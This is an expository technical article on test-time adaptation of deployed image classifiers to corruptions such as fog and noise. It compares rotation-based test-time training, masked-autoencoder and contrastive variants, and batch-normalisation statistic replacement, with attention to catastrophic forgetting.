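# Test-time adaptation of deployed image classifiers under common corruptions, and the problem of forgetting

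## Corrupted images, adaptation after deployment, and what forgetting means

Test-time adaptation changes a trained model after deployment, using the unlabelled inputs it receives. Image classifiers are neural networks that sort pictures into fixed classes such as "car" or "dog". Noise, blur, bad weather and heavy compression are known to lower their accuracy, often on pictures that a person would still recognise at a glance, and adaptation is meant to reduce this loss.

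When a vehicle whose classifier learned from clear-weather photographs drives into fog, contrast drops, edges soften and the classifier starts to make mistakes. Nobody on board can supply correct labels, and the first seconds yield only a few frames. Accuracy can fall steeply. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) recorded 69.8% accuracy on clean images for ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network choosing among 1,000 classes. In *DIRA*, Ghobrial, Zheng and colleagues (2022) measured 13.7% for the same kind of network under the heaviest fog in Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark. Ghobrial and colleagues argue that taking vehicles out of service for retraining becomes impractical as their number grows, and they want a classifier to recover using only 2 to 100 images instead.

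Fog lasts, which helps the vehicle. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) points out that a car in a sandstorm faces the same weather frame after frame, and that dirt on a factory camera spoils every picture in much the same way. A few unlabelled frames therefore carry information about all the frames that follow. But when the road clears, a classifier that has adapted to fog may have become worse at everything else.

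### The corruption benchmarks

Most of the evidence on adaptation comes from three datasets of artificially corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich built the largest, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 corruption algorithms to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard 1,000-class dataset.

| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
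| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, patterned windows, a fast-moving camera, a camera rushing forward |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice on the lens, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting conditions, local stretching, enlarged low-resolution images, lossy compression |

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five levels of severity, which makes 75 degraded versions of the whole set. Where they could, the authors also varied the corruption within a level. For example, the fog algorithm generates a new cloud for every picture. They asked researchers not to train on these 15 corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure behaviour on unfamiliar ones, and supplied one extra corruption per group for further experiments. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to the 10,000 small test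 pictures in each of CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred).

The simplest score is top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the network's highest-ranked class is the right one. Top-1 error is the remainder. Because some corruptions are harder than others, Hendrycks and Dietterich also divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network that serves as a yardstick. With $E_{s,c}^{f}$ for the top-1 error of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error and its mean over the 15 corruptions are

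$$\mathrm{CE}_c^{f}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}^{f}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\mathrm{CE}_c^{f}.$$

Papers report both as percentages. ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of ResNet-18, has a corruption error of 66 on fog, so it makes about two thirds as many mistakes on foggy images as AlexNet does. Its mean corruption error (mCE) is 76.7. An mCE can exceed 100, and that of the compact SqueezeNet is 104.4.

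An mCE is thus a ratio, though it is easily misread as a percentage of images. Schneider and colleagues report that the unadapted ResNet-50 with an mCE of 76.7 has a top-1 accuracy of 39.2%, averaged over corruptions and severities. Adaptation papers mostly report only severity 5, where *AcTTA* (Kim, Han and Hwang, 2026) lists an error of 82.0%, or 18.0% accuracy, for an unadapted ResNet-50.

A network can also get a better mCE by being more accurate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore offer a relative version that subtracts the clean error before dividing, so that it measures only the increase in error under corruption. On that measure they found negligible progress from AlexNet to the ResNets. The newer networks made fewer mistakes on corrupted images largely because they were more accurate overall.

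### What synthetic corruption leaves out

The algorithms work on finished photographs, so they change the fog and nothing else in the scene. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), lists further gaps between benchmarks and real conditions. Real changes are open-ended and often occur in combination. The mix of objects may shift along with the weather, and some objects may belong to none of the trained classes. Standard tests hold severity at its maximum and present the corruptions in a fixed order, which methods can implicitly exploit. Consecutive frames from a real camera tend to show the same few kinds of object, whereas benchmark batches mix the classes freely.

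Photographs of real bad weather suggest that these gaps matter. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) tested a network trained on ordinary street scenes on real images of fog, night, rain and snow. The task was segmentation, in which the network labels every pixel, and the score was the overlap between predicted and true regions. Without adaptation, the network scored 69.1% in fog and 40.3% at night. None of the 15 corruptions represents night, and brightness, the one tied to daylight, was the mildest for the ResNet-18 that Ghobrial and colleagues tested. Segmentation scores do not translate into classification accuracy, but the contrast is reason enough not to treat a benchmark average as a prediction of performance on the road.

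### Covariate shift, and three ways to prepare for it

The formal name for the vehicle's problem is covariate shift. Write $x$ for an image, $y$ for its class, $p_s$ for the source domain (the distribution the classifier was trained on) and $p_t$ for the target domain (the changed distribution it meets in use). Covariate shift holds when

$$p_s(x)\neq p_t(x)\quad\text{and}\quad p_s(y\mid x)=p_t(y\mid x).$$

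Under covariate shift, the images change but the relation between image and class does not, so a lorry in fog is still a lorry. Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change. The survey by Maharana and colleagues gives the example of a medical classifier trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients, then deployed in a region where the disease is common. Adaptation to common corruptions assumes only covariate shift. That assumption helps little at high severity, because dense fog can hide an object completely, and adaptation cannot recover a class that the pixels no longer reveal.

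Engineers can make a classifier more robust before deployment, usually by training it on deliberately distorted images. Schneider and colleagues report that AugMix, a method that mixes distortions, lowers ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 65.3 without any adaptation. But this approach requires engineers to anticipate the corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not carry over to other blurs.

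Ordinary domain adaptation trains a model on labelled source images and unlabelled target images together, then freezes it. To use this method, the vehicle would need access to the original training set when the fog appears. Privacy rules and limited storage and bandwidth often prevent that.

Test-time adaptation updates the source model, which is the classifier trained on clean data, using unlabelled incoming images and not the labelled training set. In practice, some methods need a little more than this. Some store a compact summary of the source data, and test-time training, which updates shared layers by solving a second task on the incoming images, requires the original training to include that task. Other methods work with any pretrained network.

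### Episodic and continual tests

In an episodic test, the experimenter lets the source model adapt to one corruption, scores it, and reloads the source model before the next corruption. In a continual test, the experimenter never reloads the source model, so the network's changes from Gaussian noise carry over to shot noise and then through the rest of the 15 corruptions. The network receives no signal that the corruption has changed.

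Wang and colleagues set the pattern for testing continual adaptation. Their CIFAR-10-C stream has 10,000 images of each corruption type at severity 5. They score each prediction as soon as the network makes it, so later learning cannot correct earlier mistakes. They also built a more gradual stream, in which severity rises from 1 to 5 and falls back to 1 before the corruption type changes.

The episodic test relies on knowing where one condition ends and the next begins, information that is rarely available in a vehicle. Reloading the source weights is easy because a copy can stay on board, but it is hard to know when to reload them. The episodic test also prevents damage done during one corruption from carrying over to the next, so a method can appear safe in this test and still fail over a long drive.

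### Batch normalisation

Many adaptation methods work through one component of the network. A convolutional network turns a picture into a stack of channels, each recording how strongly some visual pattern appears at each position. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that puts the values in every channel, called activations, on a common scale:

$$\hat{x}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^{2}+\epsilon}},\qquad y=\gamma\hat{x}+\beta.$$

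Here $x$ is an activation, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of its channel, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant for numerical stability. Along with its other weights, the network learns a scale parameter $\gamma$ and a shift parameter $\beta$ for each channel, which allow it to undo the normalisation where that would improve its performance on the task.

During training, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the current batch, over all its images and all positions. In use, it substitutes fixed values averaged over many training batches, so that the prediction for an image does not depend on the other images in its batch. These stored values are the batch normalisation statistics, and they come from clear-weather images.

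Suppose a channel's activations follow a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 2 on clean pictures, and that fog reduces the mean to 1 and the standard deviation to 0.5. Take $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, and let the next step of the network set every negative value to zero, as is common. On clean pictures, about half the activations stay above zero after normalization. In fog, an activation still has to exceed 2 because the layer still subtracts the clean mean. That threshold is now two standard deviations above the foggy mean, so only about 2% of activations pass it. The channel's output is then nearly all zeros, even though the pattern it detects may still be present in the picture. Kim and colleagues describe the same effect in real networks, where mismatched statistics push informative responses below the cut-off.

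Layer normalisation computes its mean and variance over all the channels of a single image. Group normalisation, which Wu and He (2018) proposed in *Group Normalization*, computes them over one group of channels at a time. Both keep learned scale and shift parameters, but neither depends on the other images in the batch or stores training statistics that could go out of date.

### Three failures under one name

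Researchers use "catastrophic forgetting" for largely unrelated failures. It usually means source forgetting, where the classifier does worse on clean source images after adaptation than before. Maharana and colleagues also count worse performance on earlier target domains, though they note that most methods are designed to preserve performance on the source domain.

Ghobrial and colleagues use the same phrase for few-sample overfitting, in which the model fits the handful of images used for retraining and fails to generalise to the rest of the target domain. Their results are accuracies on corrupted images, so the reduction in forgetting they report is not evidence about performance on clean images.

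A model collapses when errors build up during continued adaptation and its accuracy falls below that of the source model. This usually happens because the network learns from its own mistaken predictions and then makes more of them. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, found that all but one of the leading methods eventually did worse on a long stream of common corruptions than a model that never adapts. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) documents collapse under other shifts, including artistic renditions of ImageNet classes.

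The following accuracies, in per cent, are invented. Models A, B and C start from the same source model and adapt to 50 frames of fog, then continue through a long stream of other corruptions.

| Model | Clean pictures after fog | The 50 fog frames | Other fog pictures | End of the long stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, unadapted | 95 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| A | 78 | 74 | 72 | 66 |
| B | 94 | 98 | 51 | 60 |
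| C | 93 | 73 | 71 | 31 |

Model A shows only source forgetting. Its accuracy falls by 17 points on clean pictures and rises everywhere else. Model B has overfitted. It is nearly perfect on 50 frames that the vehicle has already passed, but no better than before on other fog pictures. Model C does very well in fog and keeps its clean accuracy, but then falls to about half the source model's score by the end of the stream. A test that scored only the other fog pictures would rank A first, with C one point behind.

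A's loss matters only if the vehicle keeps the adapted weights after the fog clears, in which case its accuracy is 17 points lower on every clear day. The vehicle can avoid this by reloading its source weights at the right moment.

In practice, networks that get worse on clean images often get worse on corrupted ones too. Kim and colleagues tested Tent, a method that makes a network's predictions more confident, on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C in sequence, without resets. Error on clean images rose from 26.7% at the first corruption to 48.4% at the last. At that point, error on the corrupted images was 57.3%, compared with 42.4% for the unadapted network.

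### Holding on and letting go

The remedies mostly amount to keeping the model near its starting point. In general form, the adapting network minimises

$$L_t(\theta)+\lambda\,d(\theta,\theta_s),$$

where $\theta$ stands for its current weights, $\theta_s$ for the source weights, $L_t$ for the adaptation loss on target images, and $d$ for some measure of distance. Elastic weight consolidation, for instance, makes changes to a weight more expensive the more that weight matters for the source domain. A very large $\lambda$ pins the network to its source weights, and it stays as poor in fog as it was on arrival. With $\lambda$ at zero it is free to fit the fog, and free to lose its accuracy on clear roads. Periodic resets strike the same bargain in time instead of distance: *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* reports a marked drop in accuracy straight after each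 one, when the network has to begin adapting again.

There is no theory yet for setting the balance. Maharana and colleagues list the relationship between the speed of adaptation, the rate of forgetting and the size of the shift as an open problem. Researchers choose $\lambda$ and its equivalents by trial and error on labelled benchmarks, but a classifier in a vehicle driving through fog has no labels to tune them with.

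The trade-off between accuracy on corrupted and clean images varies between methods. In the continual test by Kim and colleagues, AcTTA, which adjusts the functions that determine how strongly each activation passes through the network, had a lower average error than Tent on both corrupted images (34.9% against 40.9%) and clean ones (26.3% against 33.2%). Their table gives no clean error for the unadapted network, so it shows that AcTTA forgot less than Tent but not how much either method forgot.

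## Test-time training with a rotation task

Nobody on board can label the objects in a foggy frame, but software can rotate the frame by 90 degrees and have the network predict the angle, which the software already knows. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, built an adaptation method on this self-supervised auxiliary task and called it test-time training (TTT). The idea is that a network that has just practised predicting the orientation of a foggy lorry should also be better at recognising a lorry.

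### A network with two branches

Shared layers with weights $\theta_e$ turn an image's pixels into features. The network then splits into two branches. A classification branch with weights $\theta_m$ predicts the object's class, and a rotation branch with weights $\theta_s$ predicts whether the image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The branches have the same layout apart from the number of outputs. For CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues used a 26-layer ResNet and split it after the second of its three groups of layers. For ImageNet, they used ResNet-18 and split it after the third of its four groups.

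Before deployment the network learns both tasks from the same clean images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, whose classes are $y_1,\dots,y_n$. Training minimises the plain sum of the classification loss $l_m$ and the rotation loss $l_s$:

$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_m,\theta_s}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,l_m(x_i,y_i;\theta_m,\theta_e)+l_s(x_i;\theta_s,\theta_e)\,\big].$$

In use, an image $x$ arrives without its class, which puts $l_m$ out of reach. The rotation loss needs no class, and TTT lowers it by changing the shared layers:

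$$\min_{\theta_e}\; l_s(x;\theta_s,\theta_e).$$

The classification branch stays as it was. It now receives different features, though, and so may return a different class.

To classify a single foggy frame, the standard version of TTT first makes a batch of randomly cropped and mirrored copies. It rotates them, computes the rotation loss and its gradient (the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest), and moves the shared weights a small distance the opposite way. After ten such steps, each on a fresh batch of copies, the network classifies the frame and the software discards the new weights. The online version takes only one step per image but keeps the result, so the 500th foggy frame benefits from the updates made on the previous 499. Only the online version can forget, because the standard version starts from the original weights for every image.

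TTT is slow. Sun and colleagues calculate that it multiplies the time for plain classification by twice the batch size times the number of steps, so ten steps on batches of 32 would take 640 times as long. They suggest updating only on images with a high rotation loss. About 80% of their test images fell below the threshold, and the remaining 20% contained most of the network's mistakes. In preliminary trials, a single step at ten times the usual learning rate (the factor that sets the length of a step) did almost as well as ten steps. *Forget, Anticipate and Adapt* (2026) addresses the same problem for long videos with a method that decides frame by frame whether to adapt.

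### The choice of normalisation layer

Batch normalisation suits TTT badly because each batch holds copies of one picture, whose mean and variance are poor estimates for any wider set of images. Sun and colleagues therefore used group normalisation. They also tried batch normalisation, updating only on images with a high rotation loss. The standard version of TTT still worked, but the online version failed because the bad estimates did more harm over thousands of steps.

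The switch to group normalisation alone had a large effect. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, the unadapted classifier with batch normalisation had a mean error of 46.5% over the 15 corruptions, and standard TTT reduced that to 35.9%. The classifier with group normalisation had an error of 34.6% without adaptation. Differences between TTT's published scores and those of a method that runs on a batch-normalised network are therefore partly due to the normalisation layers.

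### When a rotation step helps classification

A step that lowers the rotation loss may not lower the classification loss, but Sun and colleagues prove a condition under which it does. They assume that the gradients of the classification loss, $g_m$, and the rotation loss, $g_s$, on one image are never longer than $G$. They also assume that the classification loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and $\beta$-smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance the weights move. The inner product $\langle g_m,g_s\rangle$ is positive when the two gradients point less than 90 degrees apart. If it exceeds some positive number $\epsilon$, then one step against $g_s$ with learning rate $\eta=\epsilon/(\beta G^2)$ reduces the classification loss on that image.

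The reason fits on one line. Smoothness limits how far the classification loss can stray from a straight-line forecast, so

$$l_m(\theta-\eta g_s)\;\le\; l_m(\theta)-\eta\langle g_m,g_s\rangle+\frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\lVert g_s\rVert^2\;<\;l_m(\theta)-\frac{\epsilon^2}{2\beta G^2}.$$

The term in $\eta$ is the gain from moving in a useful direction. The term in $\eta^2$ is an allowance for curvature, and for a short enough step the gain outweighs it. (Convexity plays no part in this short form of the argument, though the theorem assumes it.)

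A toy case with two shared weights shows both outcomes. Let the weights be $a=(0.5,\,0.5)$. For a foggy image, the classification branch outputs $a_1+a_2=1$ and should output 2, while the rotation branch outputs $a_1=0.5$ and should output 1.5. Each loss is half the squared error, so both losses are 0.5. The gradients are $g_m=(-1,-1)$ for classification and $g_s=(-1,0)$ for rotation, with inner product 1. A gradient step on the rotation loss with learning rate 0.5 moves the weights to $(1,\,0.5)$. The classification output rises to 1.5, and both losses fall to 0.125.

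If the correct output for the rotation branch is instead $-0.5$, with everything else unchanged, the branch's output is too high rather than too low, so $g_s=(1,0)$ and the inner product is $-1$. A step of the same size moves the weights to $(0,\,0.5)$. The rotation loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125, as before, but the classification output drops to 0.5 and its loss more than doubles, to 1.125. A vehicle can measure only the rotation loss, so it cannot distinguish this case from the previous one.

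Even in the good case, the step can be too large. A learning rate of 1 would make the classification output exactly right, but any rate above 2 would make it worse than taking no step.

The loss of a real network is not convex, so Sun and colleagues tested the condition experimentally. Across the 75 versions of CIFAR-10-C, the correlation between the average inner product and the improvement from TTT was 0.93 for standard TTT and 0.89 for online TTT. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Tent. On three corruption benchmarks, the gradient of the confidence loss aligned positively with that of the true loss, and stronger alignment was associated with larger gains.

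That is good evidence that the theorem identifies the right quantity. The theorem is less useful to an engineer, because computing $g_m$ requires the true class. Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues call the theory "intuitive but shallow" in *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022), which shares an author with the original paper. They say the theory replaces one unknown, the test distribution, with another, an auxiliary task whose gradients happen to correlate with those of the main task.

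### Results on corrupted images

Sun and colleagues shuffled each corrupted test set, treated it as a separate stream, and adapted the network to each image before classifying it. The figures below are error rates in per cent. Corrupted images are at severity 5, and the "mean" columns average over the 15 corruptions.

| Model | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C, mean | CIFAR-10-C, fog | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet-C, mean | ImageNet-C, fog |
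|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 8.9 | 34.6 | 28.1 | 31.1 | 86.6 | 84.7 |
| Joint training, no adaptation | 8.1 | 33.3 | 27.5 | 30.9 | 85.6 | 83.0 |
| Standard TTT | 7.9 | 31.0 | 25.1 | 31.0 | 83.6 | 80.0 |
| Online TTT | 8.2 | 20.4 | 16.9 | 31.2 | 66.3 | 52.4 |

Joint training is the fair baseline because that network was also trained on the rotation task. Standard TTT gains about two points over it on each benchmark, and online TTT gains 13 on CIFAR-10-C and 19 on ImageNet-C. The network learns much more about a corruption from thousands of images than from one. On ImageNet-C, accuracy had risen substantially after 10,000 images and was still rising near the end of the 50,000. The online scores are averages over whole streams, so they are a poor guide to accuracy on a vehicle that has collected only 50 frames of fog.

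The gains also vary by corruption and severity. On ImageNet-C, online TTT tripled accuracy under fog but left it at 6.6% under glass blur, the same as the plain classifier. At severity 1 on CIFAR-10-C, there was little left to gain, and online TTT's error under fog was 8.5%, compared with 8.4% for joint training.

Sun and colleagues measured an online error of 8.2% on clean CIFAR-10 by running the online method on a stream of clean images. This shows that thousands of rotation steps do no harm when the images have not changed. They did not test how a network performs on clean images after adapting to 10,000 foggy ones, so the result does not show how much adapting to a corruption makes the network forget about its source domain.

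### A rival that saw the whole test set

The most surprising comparison is with UDA-SS, a domain adaptation method from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Self-Supervision* (Sun, Tzeng and colleagues, 2019). Its classification loss covers only the labelled source images, while its self-supervised loss also covers the unlabelled target images, which pushes the network towards features that work for both. Sun and colleagues gave UDA-SS the complete corrupted test set, without labels, during training, whereas online TTT had only the images that had already arrived.

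Online TTT nevertheless had lower error than UDA-SS on 13 of the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions at severity 5. Its mean error was 20.4%, against 22.6% for UDA-SS, even though that mean includes the early images, when it had barely adapted. Its error was higher on impulse noise (30.6% against 20.8%) and contrast (15.6% against 11.6%).

A further test dropped the assumption that the corruption stays fixed. Noise increased steadily over the CIFAR-10 test set, from severity 1 to severity 5. Every method's error rose with the noise, but the error of online TTT rose more slowly than that of joint training, and for Gaussian and shot noise it also stayed below that of UDA-SS. Online TTT can therefore adapt to a gradual change in corruption. However, the noise only increased, so the test did not cover whether the network could readapt to weaker noise.

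### Whether forgetting is harmless

Sun and colleagues attribute online TTT's better results than UDA-SS to forgetting. UDA-SS has to find features that work for both clean and corrupted images, whereas online TTT can forget the clean images. They conclude that, in their setting, "forgetting is not harmful and perhaps should even be taken advantage of".

This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate forgetting. UDA-SS differs from online TTT in its whole training procedure, and nobody measured how much the online network had forgotten, although testing it on clean images would be simple. *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation* (2023) ran this test on Tent and, like Kim and colleagues, found that clean accuracy fell over the sequence of corruptions. But Tent uses a different loss, so the result does not transfer to TTT.

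Sun and colleagues also argue that forgetting past images should not be a worry, because the network has already classified them and any that came back would go through TTT again. They argue that forgetting the training set should matter little because the network learned both tasks jointly.

The first reason holds only if the network can re-adapt quickly. It has one step to adjust to the first clear frame after an hour of fog, and the ImageNet-C curves suggest that adjustment can take thousands of images. Clear frames may be easier, since the rotation branch was trained on them. The second reason seems weaker because joint training ends at deployment. After that, only the rotation loss updates the shared layers, and it does not reward features that the frozen classification branch can still use.

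In *CTA*, Barbeau, Fekri and colleagues (2025) observed such a drift in a Y-shaped network. Its auxiliary task was contrastive learning, which trains a network to match two altered views of the same picture. Over 20 rounds of adaptation, the distance between the features of corrupted CIFAR-10 images and those the classifier was trained on grew from 83.0 to 107.5.

Results on video show that the benefit of forgetting depends on the order of the images. In *Test-Time Training on Video Streams*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) adapted a network that labels every pixel of urban driving scenes, carrying its weights from one frame to the next. They replaced the rotation task with filling in hidden parts of the frame. The score on their validation videos rose from 53.8% to 55.4%, and the best results came from training on only the last second or two, which they take as evidence that some forgetting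 helps. When they shuffled the frames within each video, the same method scored below the unadapted network. They point out that a stream with one synthetic corruption is a special case, because every image has the same corruption and training on more of them can only help. The benchmark streams of 2020 were all of this kind, or close to it.

Gandelsman and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect a middle course. In a simplified linear model they summarise the training data by a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the input values vary together, and blend it with the single corrupted input $\tilde{x}$:

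$$M(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\Sigma+\alpha\,\tilde{x}\tilde{x}^{\top}.$$

The model never adapts at $\alpha=0$, and its predictions carry the bias of clean data, while at $\alpha=1$ it has forgotten its training entirely and relies on one noisy example. Some $\alpha$ above zero provably gives a lower average error than no adaptation, but the proof does not identify the value.

### What rotation cannot teach

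The most obvious limit of TTT is that the rotation branch must exist before deployment, so someone who downloads an ordinary classifier cannot use the method without going back to the training data. Multimodal language models, which answer written questions about pictures, may be an exception because they can state an angle in words. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Another Angle*, updated such models on a rotation question for each test image, with no added branch. The gains were small, at most 2.0 points on a benchmark of open-ended visual questions, and the tests did not include the common corruptions.

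The rotation task also requires upright images. The method labels an unturned picture as 0 degrees, so a camera mounted on its side would give the network wrong labels at every step. A microscope slide or a photograph taken straight down has no upright position. Gandelsman and colleagues found that rotation-based TTT reduced accuracy on ImageNet classes that a standard network recognises almost equally well after a quarter turn. The task can also be too easy. In an outdoor scene, the network can work out the angle from the horizon without learning anything about the objects.

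Sun and colleagues applied their CIFAR-10 network to frames from seven classes in VID-Robust, a collection of short video clips. Average accuracy rose from 42.4% with joint training to 45.2% with standard TTT and 45.4% with online TTT. Accuracy on dogs rose from 15.5% to 21.6% and 22.4% respectively, but accuracy on aeroplanes was 70.2% with all three methods. Many of the aeroplane frames had black margins on two sides, which make the rotation obvious, and even a person often cannot tell whether a picture of an aeroplane in open sky has been rotated. Accuracy on ships rose from 66.7% to 77.8%, but those figures equal 6/9 and 7/9, so the gain may be as little as one frame. With the ImageNet network and all 30 classes, online TTT scored 64.3% against 63.5% for joint training.

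A deeper difficulty is that the angle carries no information about the class. Liu, Kothari and colleagues (2021), in *TTT++*, consider a network that adapts for so long that its features retain nothing about the class beyond what the auxiliary label reveals. Under their assumptions its accuracy is

$$\sum_{s}P(s)\sum_{m}P(m\mid s)^2,$$

where $s$ runs over the auxiliary labels and $m$ over the classes. Software assigns rotations without regard to content, so $P(m\mid s)$ is just the frequency of the class. With ten equally common classes the sum comes to $10\times0.1^2=0.1$, which is guessing. Small steps stop far short of that extreme, as the benchmark results show. But rotation has no floor under it, and a closely related task does.

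DIRA-SS, a later method for small sets of unlabelled images, still uses rotation. Most other successors have changed the task.

### Filling in missing patches

Gandelsman and colleagues use a masked autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct the missing pixels of an image with 75% of its patches hidden. Unlike rotation prediction, this task doesn't depend on images having a usual upright orientation, and it can't be solved just by finding the horizon. For each test image, they train the network for 20 steps on the reconstruction loss, classify the image, and then restore the original weights.

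On ImageNet-C at severity 5, this raised mean accuracy over the 15 corruptions from 32.1% to 43.3%, and accuracy in fog from 38.6% to 44.7%. The mean gain was 11 points, compared with two for standard rotation-based TTT, which also resets after each image. The network was much larger and its starting accuracy more than twice as high, so the change of task may not explain the whole difference. Still, the method improved accuracy on classes of objects that look the same in every orientation, where rotation had lowered it.

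The usual way to build a strong classifier from a pretrained autoencoder is to train the whole network on classification. That worked poorly here because of forgetting. The classifier came to rely on features useful only for recognition, and the reconstruction steps then erased them. Gandelsman and colleagues instead froze the autoencoder and trained only the classification branch on top of it, so the branch could use only features that reconstruction preserves.

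The success is surprising because Sun, Tzeng and colleagues had earlier warned against tasks that predict pixels. Such tasks depend on brightness and general appearance, which a domain adaptation method should ignore. In their trials, two of these tasks did little better than no adaptation, and sometimes did worse. The difference is probably that UDA-SS needs features common to both domains, whereas a network that adapts to one foggy picture and then resets only has to work on that picture.

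### Contrastive tasks and Cross-Task Alignment

Liu and colleagues replace rotation with contrastive learning. Their method makes two altered views of each image in a batch and trains the network to give similar features to views of the same image and dissimilar features to views of different images. They chose this task because features learned this way had already proved useful for recognition.

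They also store the mean and covariance of the source features after training, and penalise the network during adaptation when the features of the test images move away from those values. This helps preserve what the network learned from the source domain by constraining its features while leaving its weights free to change. In a toy problem with two interlocking half-moons of points, a large shift cut accuracy to 50%. Plain TTT moved the class boundary further from its correct position, while the full method, TTT++, raised accuracy to 93%.

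On CIFAR-10-C, with a ResNet-50 and batches of 256, the unadapted network had an error of 29.1%. The rotation task reduced it to 14.3%, the contrastive task to 10.7%, and the contrastive task with stored statistics to 9.8%. Replacing only the batch normalisation statistics, which needs no auxiliary task, gave an error of 15.7%, 1.4 points higher than rotation.

Contrastive learning compares each image with others, so it does not suit a single frame. *TTAPS* (2022) instead compares the frame with prototypes, which are cluster centres that the network learned during training. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2023) learns the auxiliary task instead of using one chosen by hand. During training, an inner loop adapts the network to each image as if it were a test image, and an outer loop adjusts the auxiliary task until that adaptation improves performance on the main task. In effect, this builds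 in the correlation between gradients that the 2020 theorem had to assume.

Cross-Task Alignment (CTA), the method of Barbeau and colleagues, replaces the forked network with two separate networks of the same design. They train both on clean images, one to classify and the other on the contrastive task. They then freeze the classifier and continue training the contrastive network on clean images so that its features for each image match the classifier's. In use, the classifier's final layer takes the contrastive network's features as input. Adaptation updates the whole contrastive network with the contrastive loss and leaves the final layer frozen. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with corrupted images at severity 5. ReC-TTT was the strongest earlier method in their comparison.

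| Dataset | Clean: classifier | Clean: after alignment | Corrupted: classifier | Corrupted: after alignment | Corrupted: CTA after adaptation | Corrupted: ReC-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.81 | 96.86 | 65.99 | 71.73 | 87.42 | 82.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.54 | 82.96 | 42.93 | 46.66 | 63.95 | 60.66 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 73.69 | 72.77 | 25.45 | 24.69 | 41.76 | 37.49 |

On CIFAR-10-C, alignment accounted for nearly six of the 21 points before the network had adapted. On TinyImageNet, it slightly reduced accuracy on both clean and corrupted images, but adaptation more than made up the loss on the corrupted ones. During adaptation, CTA's features moved slightly closer to those suited to the classifier, from a distance of 192.1 to 190.4, whereas the Y-shaped network's features had moved away. CTA's features started much further away, so the direction of change is more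 informative than the distances themselves.

CTA works with any architecture and can start from a pretrained classifier, which removes one obstacle to using TTT. It still needs the source images for the alignment stage. Barbeau and colleagues adapted on batches of 128 images, with about 20 passes over each batch, and a vehicle would not have that many images in its first seconds of fog. They report clean accuracy only from before adaptation, so source forgetting remains unmeasured for CTA, as it does for the original TTT.

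## Replacing batch normalisation statistics

In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the rotation task beat a far simpler method by only 1.4 points. The simpler method replaces only the batch normalisation statistics, which are the stored means and variances of the network's activations on clean images. It leaves every learned weight unchanged, needs no second branch and computes no gradients. Later papers call it NORM, BN-adapt or test-time normalisation. Schneider and colleagues tested it on common corruptions at about the same time as Nado, Padhy and colleagues did in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020).

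### How fog changes a mean and a variance

Fog blends each pixel with a pale, nearly uniform colour. Suppose it keeps a share $a$ of a pixel's original value $x_i$ and fills the rest with a grey level $g$. A filter in the network's first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels in a small window, with weights $w_i$. In fog that sum becomes

$$\sum_i w_i\big(a x_i+(1-a)g\big)=a\sum_i w_i x_i+(1-a)\,g\sum_i w_i .$$

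Every response shrinks by the same factor and shifts by the same amount. This changes the channel's mean and standard deviation, but a strong response is still strong compared with the others. If the layer subtracts the mean of the foggy responses and divides by their standard deviation, $a$ and $g$ cancel, and the next layer receives what it would have received in clear air.

In the earlier example, fog lowered a channel's mean from 2 to 1 and its standard deviation from 2 to 0.5, and only about 2% of its activations stayed above zero. Replacing the statistics lowers the cut-off from 2 to 1, so half of the activations stay above zero, as they do on a clear day.

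Noise is harder to undo. Independent noise of variance $s^2$ does not change the channel's mean but adds $s^2\sum_i w_i^2$ to its variance. Normalising with new statistics returns the total spread to its usual size but does not remove the noise. If the noise has doubled the variance, the object's contribution to the response falls to about 71% of its normal strength.

The software switches the batch normalisation layers to training mode, so that each layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch. The images pass through the network once, and later layers compute their statistics from activations that earlier layers have already corrected. The learned scale and shift parameters stay fixed.

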